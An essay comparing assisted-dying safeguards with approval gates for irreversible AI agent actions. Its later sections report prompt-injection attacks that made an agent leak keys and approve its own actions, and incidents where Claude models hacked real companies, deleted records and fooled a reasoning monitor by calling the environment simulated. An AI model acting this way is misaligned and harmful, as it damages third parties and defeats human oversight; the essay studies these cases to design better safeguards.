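# What assisted-dying safeguards teach about authorizing irreversible actions by AI agents

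## How assisted dying and AI agents' actions are authorized

Assisted dying means ending a person's life at their request under a legal procedure. In euthanasia a clinician gives the lethal drug, and in assisted suicide the person takes it themselves. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, lists the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada, Spain, Australia, New Zealand and parts of the United States among the places that permit some form of it. In the nine countries it compared, assisted deaths made up 0.1% to 5.3% of all deaths in 2023. Legislators in each country had to decide who may approve an irreversible act, what that person must check first, and who reviews the decision afterwards.

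An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Some of an agent's actions are irreversible too, meaning that nobody can undo their effects in the time available without unreasonable expense or effort. An agent may delete data along with the backups, send money to a stranger's account, or change a system while customers are using it. Companies that run agents therefore have to answer much the same questions as the legislators did, with far less experience to draw on. Oregon has figures on assisted dying going back to 1998, and Dutch committees have judged cases since 2002. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards from these laws on AI agents, so although the medical results are measured, any lesson for agents is an argument by analogy. The comparison does not depend on whether assisted dying should be legal.

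### A Dutch case from request to review

Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands. The law exempts only a doctor who meets six conditions, the due care criteria, and then reports the death, according to the RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), a guide in which the country's five regional euthanasia review committees (RTE) explain how they judge cases. Patients have no right to euthanasia, and a doctor may refuse even when a case meets every condition. The suffering must have a medical basis, but the patient need not be dying. Under the Act, which the committees publish in English as the RTE's *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, the doctor must:

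- (a) be convinced that the patient is asking freely and after careful thought;
- (b) be convinced that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improving;
- (c) have told the patient about the illness and the outlook;
- (d) have concluded, together with the patient, that no reasonable alternative exists;
- (e) have consulted at least one other, independent doctor, who has seen the patient and given a written opinion on points (a) to (d);
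- (f) carry out the act itself with due medical care.

The committees' annual report, the RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a man in his eighties whose case went through all of this. He had cerebellar ataxia, a movement disorder caused by brain damage. It very probably came from a drug he took for a heart rhythm disorder, and the heart disorder was too severe for him to stop taking it. He could no longer stand or walk alone, had lost nearly all use of his hands, and depended on others for his care. He first raised euthanasia with his family doctor almost two years before he died, and explicitly asked for it a year and a half before he died. A spoken request is enough under Dutch law. The RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* says the patient must make it in person and without pressure from others. The patient must also have decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and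 communicate this particular decision when making it.

The doctor then called in a SCEN doctor, one of a group of Dutch doctors specially trained to give the independent opinion that criterion (e) requires. The consultant should not work in the same practice as the doctor, be related to the doctor or patient, or be treating the patient. The consultant first visited about six months before the man's death. The man did not yet find his suffering unbearable, so the case did not meet criterion (b), but a second visit remained possible. Soon afterwards someone close to the man fell ill, and he put his request on hold because he did not want a grieving relative to lose him at the same time. Three months after that person died, the man's symptoms were much worse, he found them unbearable, and his request became concrete again. The consultant returned a few days before the euthanasia and concluded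 that the case met the criteria. The committees expect a second visit, or at least a phone call, when much time has passed or the patient's condition has changed, because a consultant's report is valid only for a limited time.

A consultant advises the doctor, who makes the decision. A doctor who goes ahead against the advice must later give the committee convincing reasons. No outside body gives permission in advance, and the Act forbids committee members from expressing an opinion on a euthanasia that a doctor is still planning.

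In this case the doctor used the drugs, doses and method that the medical profession's guideline recommends. A doctor who has performed euthanasia must notify the municipal coroner and submit a reasoned report along with the consultant's report. The coroner sends the file to the regional committee, where a secretary sorts it before a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist judge it. Around 95% of files raise no questions, and the members assess those online. They discuss the rest at a meeting and may ask the doctor to come and explain. For criteria (a), (b) and (d), the members ask whether the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that they were met. Criteria (c), (e) and (f) concern facts, so the members ask whether the doctor did what the law requires. If they find a breach, they must inform the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate. They found no breach in the case of the man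 with ataxia. In 2025 the committees received 10,341 notifications, took 37 days on average to send a judgment, and found a breach in seven cases.

### Waiting periods and permission in advance

Oregon's law relies on repeated requests and a waiting period. It covers adults with a terminal illness that will kill them within six months, and two doctors must confirm that the patient qualifies. The patient must ask once in writing and twice aloud, with at least 15 days between the two spoken requests. At the second spoken request, the doctor must offer the patient a chance to withdraw. FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes Protective Proceedings; Powers of Attorney; Trusts § 127.840* (2023) reproduces the statute's wording. Since 2020, patients likely to die before the 15 days are up can get an exemption. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary*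 (2026), 30% of patients who received a prescription in 2025 had an exemption.

The Oregon doctor approves a prescription, and the patient decides later whether to use it. Of the 637 people who received one in 2025, 358 had died from taking the drug by late January 2026, and another 100 had died of other causes without taking it. The authority did not know whether the remaining 179 had taken it. Oregon has no counterpart to the Dutch committees. Doctors file forms, and the state publishes statistics and reports breaches to the licensing board. But in *Opening statement*, Jeanne (2023), a state health official, told Irish legislators that the law adds no medical oversight beyond what applies to other care.

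In Spain the patient must ask twice in writing, and a committee examines the case both before and after the death, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Assisted dying in practice*, a 2025 study of 15 jurisdictions. The Australian state of Victoria requires two doctors' assessments, at least nine days between the first and final requests, and then a permit for the doctor, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill* (2025).

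### An agent's action from proposal to execution

Much of what an agent can do depends on software outside the AI model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and describes it as the layer that supplies control logic, constraints and monitoring. The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Between the text and the action, a company can place an approval gate, where the action waits until a person, a rule or another system allows it.

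Suppose a company that hosts websites and email has an AI agent that receives 1,000 requests a month to delete a customer's account and its backups. Of these requests, 20 are mistaken, meaning that the account's rightful owner does not want it deleted. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

One of these requests comes from a design studio that wants the company to close its "old shop account". The agent looks up the studio, finds two accounts with shops on them, and chooses the older one. The model then proposes the deletion by writing a structured line with the name of the delete function, the account number and an instruction to include the backups. Before any data is deleted, the harness checks the proposal against the company's rules and holds it, because a deletion that includes backups needs approval.

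The question now goes to an approver, who may be an employee or an automated reviewer (a separate AI model or program that judges a proposed action before it runs). An approver who sees only "Delete account 4471?" has little information on which to decide. If the approver can also see the studio's message and both accounts, they may notice that the older shop took an order yesterday and can ask the studio which account it meant. If the approver says yes, the harness runs the command, which deletes the shop and its backups, then records the command and returns the result to the agent.

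Six parts of such a gate are open to choice, and each has a rough counterpart in the Dutch procedure.

| Part of the gate | Hosting company | Dutch euthanasia |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: which actions must stop | Every deletion that includes backups | Every euthanasia |
| File: what the approver can examine | The customer's message, the account details, the exact command | Medical records, conversations with the patient, the consultant's report |
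| Approver: who decides | An employee, a fixed rule or an automated reviewer | The doctor, after consulting an independent colleague |
| Scope: what a yes covers, and for how long | This command on this account, today | This patient, while the consultant's report is still current |
| Default: what happens without a yes | The account stays | The doctor does not act |
| Record: what remains for later review | A log of the request, the decision and the command | The doctor's report and the consultant's report |

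A mistake in any one part can make the others ineffective. If the scope is too wide, for instance, the approver has given a standing permission, which covers later actions without the agent having to ask again. The agent may then delete many accounts on a single approval. A gate on the delete function is also useless if the agent can erase the same files with an ordinary command on the storage server.

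The row on approvers does not show that the Dutch doctor who decides on a request also carries it out. A company that copied this arrangement would let an agent approve its own deletions, as long as the agent got an outside opinion first and someone reviewed the record afterwards. An approval gate is appealing mostly because it separates these roles, so the system proposing an action cannot approve it.

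### Two errors

An authorization check can allow a wrong act, and it can block or delay a right one. The man with ataxia faced both risks. Euthanasia based on the consultant's first visit would have ended his life while he could still bear his condition. Permanently closing his case after that visit would have left him without help six months later, when he could no longer bear it.

Published records cover wrongful approvals much better than wrongful refusals. The Dutch committees review only cases in which euthanasia took place. According to the foreword of their annual report, it contains no figures on requests that doctors did not grant, which may outnumber those they did. By the Nuffield Trust's count, 51% of requests in Queensland and 49% in Victoria ended in an assisted death, but those percentages don't show why the rest did not. Some patients may have changed their minds, died first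 or failed to qualify, and only some of these outcomes would be errors.

The evidence of delay is better. Dutch patients with a psychiatric disorder often turn to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, which takes on requests that people's own doctors cannot or will not handle. *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide in patients* (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024) reports waits of up to two years before the centre can consider such a request. According to the Nuffield Trust, Washington State legislators allowed physician assistants and advanced nurse practitioners to assess patients, partly because advocates had warned that people in rural areas struggled to find a doctor.

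For the hosting company the trade-off is a matter of arithmetic. With no gate, the agent carries out all 20 mistaken deletions each month and keeps nobody waiting. If the gate stops everything for good, no account is lost by mistake and 980 customers do not get what they properly asked for. Any other gate lies between these extremes. Let *c* be the share of mistaken requests that it stops and *f* the share of correct requests that it stops as well, and assume that someone eventually sorts out every stopped request correctly. Each month, then:

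- wrong deletions that still happen = 20 × (1 − *c*)
- correct deletions that have to wait = 980 × *f*

Suppose a gate stops 90% of the mistaken requests and 5% of the correct ones. Two wrong deletions go through, and 49 customers wait. The gate saves 18 accounts and causes 49 delays, so, ignoring the approver's time, it is better than no gate if losing an account does more harm than about three delays, as it surely does for most businesses. If the company tightens the gate until it stops 95% of the mistaken requests and 20% of the correct ones, one wrong deletion goes through and 196 customers wait. The tighter gate saves one more account a month but adds 147 delays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is in the account and how much harm the delays do.

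On the same numbers, 49 of every 50 requests are correct, so an employee who approves them all without reading is right 98% of the time. This encourages approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions, most of them harmless.

### Limits of the comparison

A patient who asks for assisted dying is also the person who will die. Much of the Dutch procedure depends on this, because the doctor and the consultant can talk to the person with the most to lose and find out whether the wish is real. The harm from an AI agent's action often falls on people who did not request it. An employee with a grudge can ask a hosting company's agent to delete their employer's account, including the orders of customers who have never heard of the hosting company. A request can be sincere and the action still wrong. Checking a request to an agent must therefore include checking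 whose data or money is at stake and whether the person asking has the right to dispose of it.

Scale is a harder limit. The Dutch committees received about 28 notifications a day in 2025 and had 54 members to judge them. Agents can take thousands of actions an hour; at 3,000 an hour, a company's agents would match the committees' yearly total in under three and a half hours. People cannot judge every action at that rate. They can still judge selected actions, such as the hosting company's deletions, which at 12,000 a year are close to the Dutch caseload. Safeguards that take hours of expert time can carry over only where something has first reduced the number of actions to about this level.

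Delay is also usually more harmful in assisted dying than in agents' work. A dying patient spends a waiting period in pain or may not live to the end of it, which is why Oregon introduced its exemption. An agent can usually wait a few days to close an account. This is a reason to make authorization slower and stricter for agents than for patients, although there are exceptions, such as when an agent has to cut off an intruder who is copying customer data.

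Finally, a company can sometimes make the action reversible. The hosting company could switch the account off, keep the backups for another 30 days and erase them only if nobody complains. Most of the 20 mistaken requests would then leave the victims without a website for only a few days, and the checks before deletion could be far more lenient. The company would have to pay for the extra storage, and it would need another process for customers with good reason to want their data erased immediately. Assisted dying has no equivalent, because a doctor can postpone the act or prepare it more carefully but cannot make it reversible.

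## Deciding which actions need authorization

An authorization procedure starts with a rule about which cases it covers. Assisted-dying laws set conditions that a patient must meet, and a company that runs an agent decides which actions need authorization. A patient who fails the conditions is refused, while an agent's action that the rule doesn't cover goes ahead without review. But the drafters of both rules face much the same choice. They can write a criterion that anyone can apply, or they can describe what matters and trust someone to recognize it.

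### A number or a judgment

Oregon's six-month prognosis limit looks exact, while the Dutch condition of unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement plainly requires judgment. *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026), an appendix to a *Harvard Law Review* note, lists many variations. Queensland's limit is twelve months, and New South Wales's is six, or twelve for neurodegenerative diseases. The Australian Capital Territory requires only that the patient be approaching the end of life, and Belgium has no prognosis limit for adults. Victoria requires both a prognosis within a time limit and suffering that nobody can relieve in a way the patient finds tolerable.

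The time limit doesn't specify how likely death must be within that period. Nahm, Stockler and Kiely (2022), in *Voluntary assisted dying*, quote the wording in Victoria and South Australia, which requires a condition "expected to cause death within weeks or months, not exceeding 6 months". One doctor could require a 90% chance that the patient will die in time and another could accept 51%, with both applying the same six-month limit.

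Doctors' forecasts are also often wrong. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* compared forecasts in British urgent care records with what happened to the patients. Of the 39,840 people whom clinicians expected to die within a year, 9,114 (23%) lived longer. Of the 55,347 whom they expected to live longer, 9,427 (17%) died within the year. If those forecasts had decided who qualified under a one-year limit, the first group would have qualified by mistake, and the limit would have wrongly excluded the second, who made up 23% of everyone who died within the year.

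Shorter forecasts are no more reliable. In the same records, predictions of death within two weeks were right 74% of the time (80% for cancer and 64% for respiratory disease). *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer and found that when doctors and nurses agreed on a forecast of days, weeks or months, they were right 62% of the time. Cancer is probably the easier case, because the final decline tends to be short and recognizable. Yet White, Reid and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* that earlier reviews had covered only cancer patients. Direct tests of the six-month cutoff are scarcer. Vu, Warner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Utility of Six-Month Prognosis to Predict Survival* that nobody had compared the six-month prognosis in nursing home records with how long residents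 lived.

A prognosis is still easier to check than a judgment that suffering is unbearable, because anyone can compare a forecast with the date of death, at least for patients who do not take the drug. Nobody can verify later whether suffering was unbearable, so the Dutch committees judge only whether the doctor's conviction was reasonable. But the judgment is about what matters, the patient's suffering. The man with ataxia came to qualify because his suffering grew worse, which would have made no difference under a prognosis rule.

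### Conditions that change

Canada's 2016 law covered only people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. An Act of Parliament removed that requirement on 17 March 2021, but the procedure is stricter for patients whose death is not reasonably foreseeable and takes at least 90 days. The same Act was to make people whose only condition is a mental illness eligible from 2023, but Parliament postponed that change to 2024 and then to 2027. Colombia's Constitutional Court also removed the requirement for a terminal prognosis in 2021.

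In Belgium the mix of cases has changed without any comparable vote. The Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia's *Publication of the 2025 figures for euthanasia in Belgium* (2026) reports 4,486 cases, 12.4% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,327 (29.6%) were based on polypathology, meaning several chronic conditions that treatment no longer helps, and that share is rising. The doctor expected death soon in 687 of these polypathology cases but not in the other 640. Across all diagnoses, cases in which death was not expected soon rose 20%, from 932 to 1,117. The commission asked doctors to clarify the procedure or the essential requirements in 138 cases, approved all of them after the doctors explained, and sent none of the year's cases to prosecutors.

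These developments can be read as drift. A legislature makes a narrow group eligible, each new case is accepted because it resembles the last, and after some years the procedure covers people its drafters did not have in mind. On this reading, Canada's foreseeability condition was a safeguard that lasted less than five years, and Belgium's growing polypathology group shows how broadly "serious and incurable" can be interpreted when no single disease has to meet that standard.

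The other reading is that societies are revising their rules on purpose, as they revise other laws. Canada's Parliament debated and passed the extension openly, and it showed restraint by twice postponing the part on mental illness. Belgium never promised to confine euthanasia to dying adults. Its population is ageing, 45% of its euthanasia patients in 2025 were 80 or older, and old people often have several illnesses at once.

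For Canada, the second reading fits the facts better because an elected body made the change and can reverse it. The Belgian figures fit either reading. They don't show whether doctors now accept requests they would have refused ten years ago, because the commission counts only euthanasia that took place. A numerical limit is harder to loosen unnoticed than a condition based on judgment, which can loosen without anyone amending it.

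### Reversibility and impact

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Some actions then run automatically, a rule forbids others, and a person decides on the rest. Both criteria are necessary because some irreversible actions are harmless, such as deleting a temporary file, and some reversible ones are not. Giving a stranger administrator rights takes a second to undo, but the stranger may have copied everything by then. Huang and Zhou warn that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

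Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that uses exact lines where it can and judgment elsewhere. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The developers give every type of action one of three labels in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. It runs without a question.
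- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A separate AI model decides whether to ask the user.

The middle label exists because the type of action isn't enough to determine whether approval is needed. A click may open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The judging model receives the proposed action, the task history and four questions. The questions are whether the action has real-world consequences for the user's safety or security, whether it makes changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo, whether it affects data, privacy or the state of the system, and whether it affects other people. A yes to any of them requires approval, and the model is instructed to require it when in doubt.

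Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including requests to read private keys, fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. All failed against the default configuration. This is a good result for the whole system but weak evidence about the sorting, because the agent also worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), used a browser without the user's passwords, and needed approval for new plans. In one test the agent printed all its environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys, and the attack failed only because the sandbox held no such keys. With the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to send out private keys and to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

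The researchers did not report how often the judging model misclassified an action. They interviewed 12 users, and six thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Users wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more questions than strictly necessary, so even people using the same system for the same tasks would disagree about which actions need approval.

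### What Claude Code's reviewer blocks

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming. In its auto mode, an automated reviewer takes over most of the approvals that the user would otherwise give. Reading files and editing them within the project usually need no review, partly because programmers can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the default prohibitions into four groups:

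- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by mass deletion in cloud storage;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs;
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a live system or shared resources.

Only the first group is mainly about irreversibility. Several rules depend on whose property the action would affect. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, the agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. But the reviewer blocks it from deleting a database or similar resource that it did not create, unless the user named that resource.

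The user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the specific action. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that "clean up the repo" is too vague to authorize overwriting a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" is specific enough. In auto mode, a few blocks hold even when the user asks for the specific action. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, the transfer of code, secrets or other sensitive data to an outside party. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Organizations can add similar blocks of their own.

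One justification for letting a user authorize deletion but not disclosure is that people often have good reason to destroy their own files and may have copies elsewhere. Nobody can take back a secret once others know it, and the harm often falls on people outside the conversation.

In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly classified the deletion or overwrite as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Sorting actions by reversibility and impact would not have prevented those errors.

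### Who should do the sorting

Developers know what a tool does, but they can't know which of a customer's files matter. Users have a better idea, but they tend to widen permissions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, through which an agent can do nearly anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This looks like drift in the strict sense, since each user was saving a few clicks and nobody decided that agents in general should have such freedom. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

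Asking people to classify each action as it comes up is not much better, judging by a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Letting the acting agent classify its own actions may therefore seem appealing, because it has read the request, the files and the results of every previous step.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, is strong evidence against relying on that. It examines cases in which Claude models attacked real companies during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's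 database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

In July, Anthropic said the models had carried out the attacks because they mistakenly believed their targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on what the models had written, and described biased reasoning and recklessness instead. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so worse in the middle of a task that the evidence gave it reason to stop. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more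 often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. It then deleted some of the company's records. The hosting agent that picks the older of two shops makes the same kind of inference, though it looks harmless.

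These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high for the agent's own classification to be the only check before an irreversible action.

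A separate reviewer helps, provided it does not rely on the agent's explanation of events. Auto mode's reviewer normally sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that this reviewer would have blocked two of them. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the agent's explanations, though, auto mode's reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up an account number or guessed it, so the facts about the account have to come from another source, such as the company's database.

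A company can still use the agent's judgment by letting it ask for approval when no rule requires it, without letting it waive approval that a rule requires.

### Sorting the hosting company's actions

The hosting company might sort its agent's actions as follows.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account's status | Nothing to undo | Small | Runs |
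| Delete a temporary file the agent made today | No | Small | Runs |
| Switch a website off and keep its data | Yes | Lost sales until someone notices | Automated reviewer compares it with the customer's message |
| Delete an empty account and its backups | No | Usually small | Runs, up to a daily limit |
| Delete an account in use and its backups | No | Large | Employee decides |
| Send customer records outside the company | No | Large, and falls on other people | Blocked for the agent |

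The fourth row relaxes the company's present rule, under which employees review every deletion that includes backups. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 monthly requests concern accounts with no files, mailboxes or orders, and two of the 20 mistaken requests are among them. Employees would then review the other 400 requests, of which 18, or 4.5%, would be mistaken, compared with 2% under the present rule. Even if they caught all 18, they would stop only 90% of the mistakes. The company accepts losing two empty accounts a month so that employees can give the other requests more attention.

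The harness must check the database to confirm that an account is empty, because an agent that has confused two accounts will confidently describe the wrong one. The daily limit is there because 600 small deletions in one minute add up to a large action. Any action missing from the table should wait for an employee's approval, including ordinary commands on the storage server.

Employees who keep approving the same kind of deletion will want to move it to a row where it runs automatically. The company can make one person responsible for such changes, record the reason for each, and count the actions in each row every month. It should also have someone re-judge a sample of old requests under the current rules. Without that comparison, the company could not tell whether a rise in automatic deletions came from a change in the cases or in the standard, which is the same problem as in Belgium.

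## Making the first approval a real decision

After sorting, some actions still need a person's decision. In assisted dying, the first person to decide is the doctor who receives the request. At the hosting company, it is the employee who sees the proposed deletion. Either can treat the decision as a formality. The doctor can ask every required question without noticing that the patient is depressed, and the employee can click "approve" without reading the proposal.

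### What the first doctor must establish

*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) lists what Oregon requires. The first doctor must make sure the patient understands the risks and the alternatives, including hospice care. That doctor and a second one must each find that the patient can make and communicate healthcare decisions and is acting voluntarily. If either doctor is concerned that a psychiatric disorder may be impairing the patient's judgment, a psychiatrist or psychologist must see the patient. Nobody may prescribe the drug until that specialist has ruled out impaired judgment.

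Most definitions of decision-making capacity already include understanding. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, give the usual four abilities:

- understanding the relevant information;
- appreciating how it applies to one's own situation;
- weighing the options and their consequences logically;
- expressing a choice.

Someone can have three of these and lack the fourth. A depressed patient might accurately explain how palliative care helps other people and still be certain, against the evidence, that it couldn't help her.

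People have these abilities to different degrees, but the doctor has to answer yes or no. Irene Tuffrey-Wijne, a professor of palliative care who has studied Dutch case reports, told British legislators that the bar should be high and that doctors who disagree about a patient's capacity should not proceed (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She said euthanasia had gone ahead in some Dutch cases despite such disagreement. Rutger Jan van der Gaag, a former president of the Royal Dutch Medical Association, replied that no Dutch doctor can proceed if there is any doubt about capacity. The Belgian oncologist Jan Bernheim objected to a special standard for assisted dying, arguing that doctors don't force-feed patients of doubtful capacity who refuse treatment and will die without it.

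A standard test would make such disagreements easier to settle, but none exists for this purpose. Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. They looked closely at five that cover all four abilities. None suited requests for assisted suicide without adjustment, mainly because they assume the patient is choosing among treatments. Many clinicians use their own approach, so the result can depend on who does the assessment.

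### Depression and referral in Oregon

Ganzini and colleagues checked independently whether doctors were missing depression. They interviewed 58 Oregonians, most with terminal cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who had asked a doctor for assisted dying or contacted an advocacy organization about it. A psychologist visited each at home to give a questionnaire and a standard diagnostic interview. A psychiatrist then listened to recordings of the interviews, mixed with 19 from terminally ill patients who had made no such request, without knowing which group each came from.

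Fifteen of the 58 participants met the criteria for depression on at least one of the two measures. Eighteen participants received a prescription, including three of these fifteen. All three took the drug and died within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had evaluated any of them before the study. One, an elderly woman, accepted treatment afterwards and recovered from her depression before she died, but she had probably received the prescription while depressed.

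This is good evidence that depressed patients can get through the approval procedure, but weaker evidence that anyone broke the law. Oregon allows a prescription for a depressed patient whose judgment is sound, and two of the three said that depression had played no part in their decision. Even specialists find impaired judgment hard to identify. In an earlier survey of 321 Oregon psychiatrists, cited by Ganzini and colleagues, only 6% were very confident that they could tell in a single evaluation whether a disorder was impairing such a patient's judgment.

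The study is also too small to give a reliable rate. Three out of 18 is 17%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 41%. Only 28% of the eligible people the researchers contacted through the advocacy organization took part. The two measures of depression agreed on just five of the 15 cases. Most people who received a prescription were not depressed, and on average they had a weaker desire to die than the other participants who died during the study. In a later Canadian study of 155 terminally ill people who requested assisted dying, summarized in a University of Wyoming textbook, more than a quarter had a diagnosis of depression. That is close to the share in Oregon, but it describes people who requested assisted dying rather than those whom doctors approved.

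Oregon doctors now rarely refer patients for psychiatric evaluation. Of the 400 people who died in 2025 after taking the drug, doctors had referred two, according to the Oregon Health Authority. That is 0.5%, compared with 2.7% of those who died between 1998 and 2023. Even if only 4% of the 400 were depressed, that would be 16 people. Comparing those 16 with the two referrals is imperfect because the law doesn't require a referral for every depressed patient, and the figures leave out people whom a specialist found ineligible. Doctors also have less time to get to know their patients. The median relationship between doctor and patient had lasted four weeks in 2025, compared with nine weeks in the years to 2023.

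The safeguard is flawed because a specialist sees the patient only if the doctor suspects a problem, and doctors often fail to recognize depression. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 review, cites research in which British family doctors recognized 39% of their depressed patients even after training, and cancer specialists recognized 13% of severe cases. Ganzini and colleagues therefore recommend examining every patient systematically for depression. A short questionnaire would not determine whether someone's judgment is impaired, but it would mean that referral no longer depended on the doctor's impression.

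An approval gate has the same flaw if employees are told to "escalate when in doubt". The employee who overlooks the recent order in the design studio's shop won't be in doubt, so they won't escalate. Checking for recent orders on every request would catch that case even if no one was suspicious.

### Coercion: few cases or poor detection

A person can have full capacity and still act under pressure. *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz* (Braun, Henking and colleagues, 2026), a German review of voluntariness in requests for assisted suicide, describes several forms that pressure could take. A carer might threaten to withdraw care. Relatives might make clear that they will be angry or disappointed if the patient chooses to live, or argue that the patient's care is too expensive. Even an offer can put pressure on someone. Critics in Canada have objected to cases in which people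 who applied to the authorities for aids such as a wheelchair ramp were told about assisted dying. Poverty or a lack of care may also push people towards death without anyone trying to influence them.

Some influence is proper, but it is hard to distinguish from improper influence. *Beyond coercion* (2024), an essay based on fieldwork in Vermont, argues that caring relationships are central to these decisions. Of those who died under Oregon's assisted-dying law in 2025, 40% had been concerned about being a burden on family or carers. Some may have been under pressure from relatives, while others may have felt that way despite their families' reassurance.

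Australian states rely on training and repeated questions. Ben White, a professor of end-of-life law, writes in *The Australian experience of safeguarding in assisted dying* that two doctors independently assess whether the choice is voluntary, after completing government-approved training and scoring at least 90% on its test. The training covers techniques such as speaking to the patient alone and exploring the patient's reasons. White writes that no ineligible person is known to have been approved. American doctors have given similar testimony. One who runs assisted-dying services in California told British legislators that he had never seen even a suspected case of coercion, according to *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025), a report by Humanists UK, which campaigns for legalization.

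Critics reply that a doctor who cannot recognize coercion will also report never having seen any. The University of Strathclyde's *‘Too difficult’ or just too dangerous?* says that about five minutes of Victoria's six-to-eight-hour training deals with spotting coercion. It adds that health professionals in Scotland are thoroughly trained to detect abuse, yet few incidents are disclosed to them. A clinical psychologist interviewed for *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* suggested that British assessors pay little attention to undue influence because they learn the legal test of capacity by rote and the test doesn't list it. *Assisted dying*, an article by an English physician, reports that one application in Victoria can take up to 60 hours of a doctor's time and that some doctors admit their assessments are less than ideal as a result.

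The number of proven cases can't settle this dispute. Suppose doctors assess 10,000 requests and find ten cases of coercion. The record would look the same whether there were ten cases and they caught them all, or 1,000 cases and they caught 1%. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to look for coercion independently of the doctors who approve requests, as Ganzini and colleagues did for depression. Braun and colleagues found hardly any empirical research on voluntariness in assisted suicide.

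Probably few approved patients have been openly threatened, because several people question each patient, at least some of them in private. Tuffrey-Wijne, a critic of the Dutch safeguards, considers "coercion" too strong a word and worries more about an implicit message that death is preferable to life with a disability. Nobody knows how common this pressure is, and a private conversation may not reveal it because the patient may have come to believe the message.

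### The test with 1,053 testers

Nobody could ethically send coerced patients to doctors to test how many the doctors would catch. Researchers can easily run a similar test with AI agents, because they can show people a dangerous command without running it. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code users.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. In each session, the tester answered ordinary permission prompts, and the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

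The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%, including nearly all those the testers caught. Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

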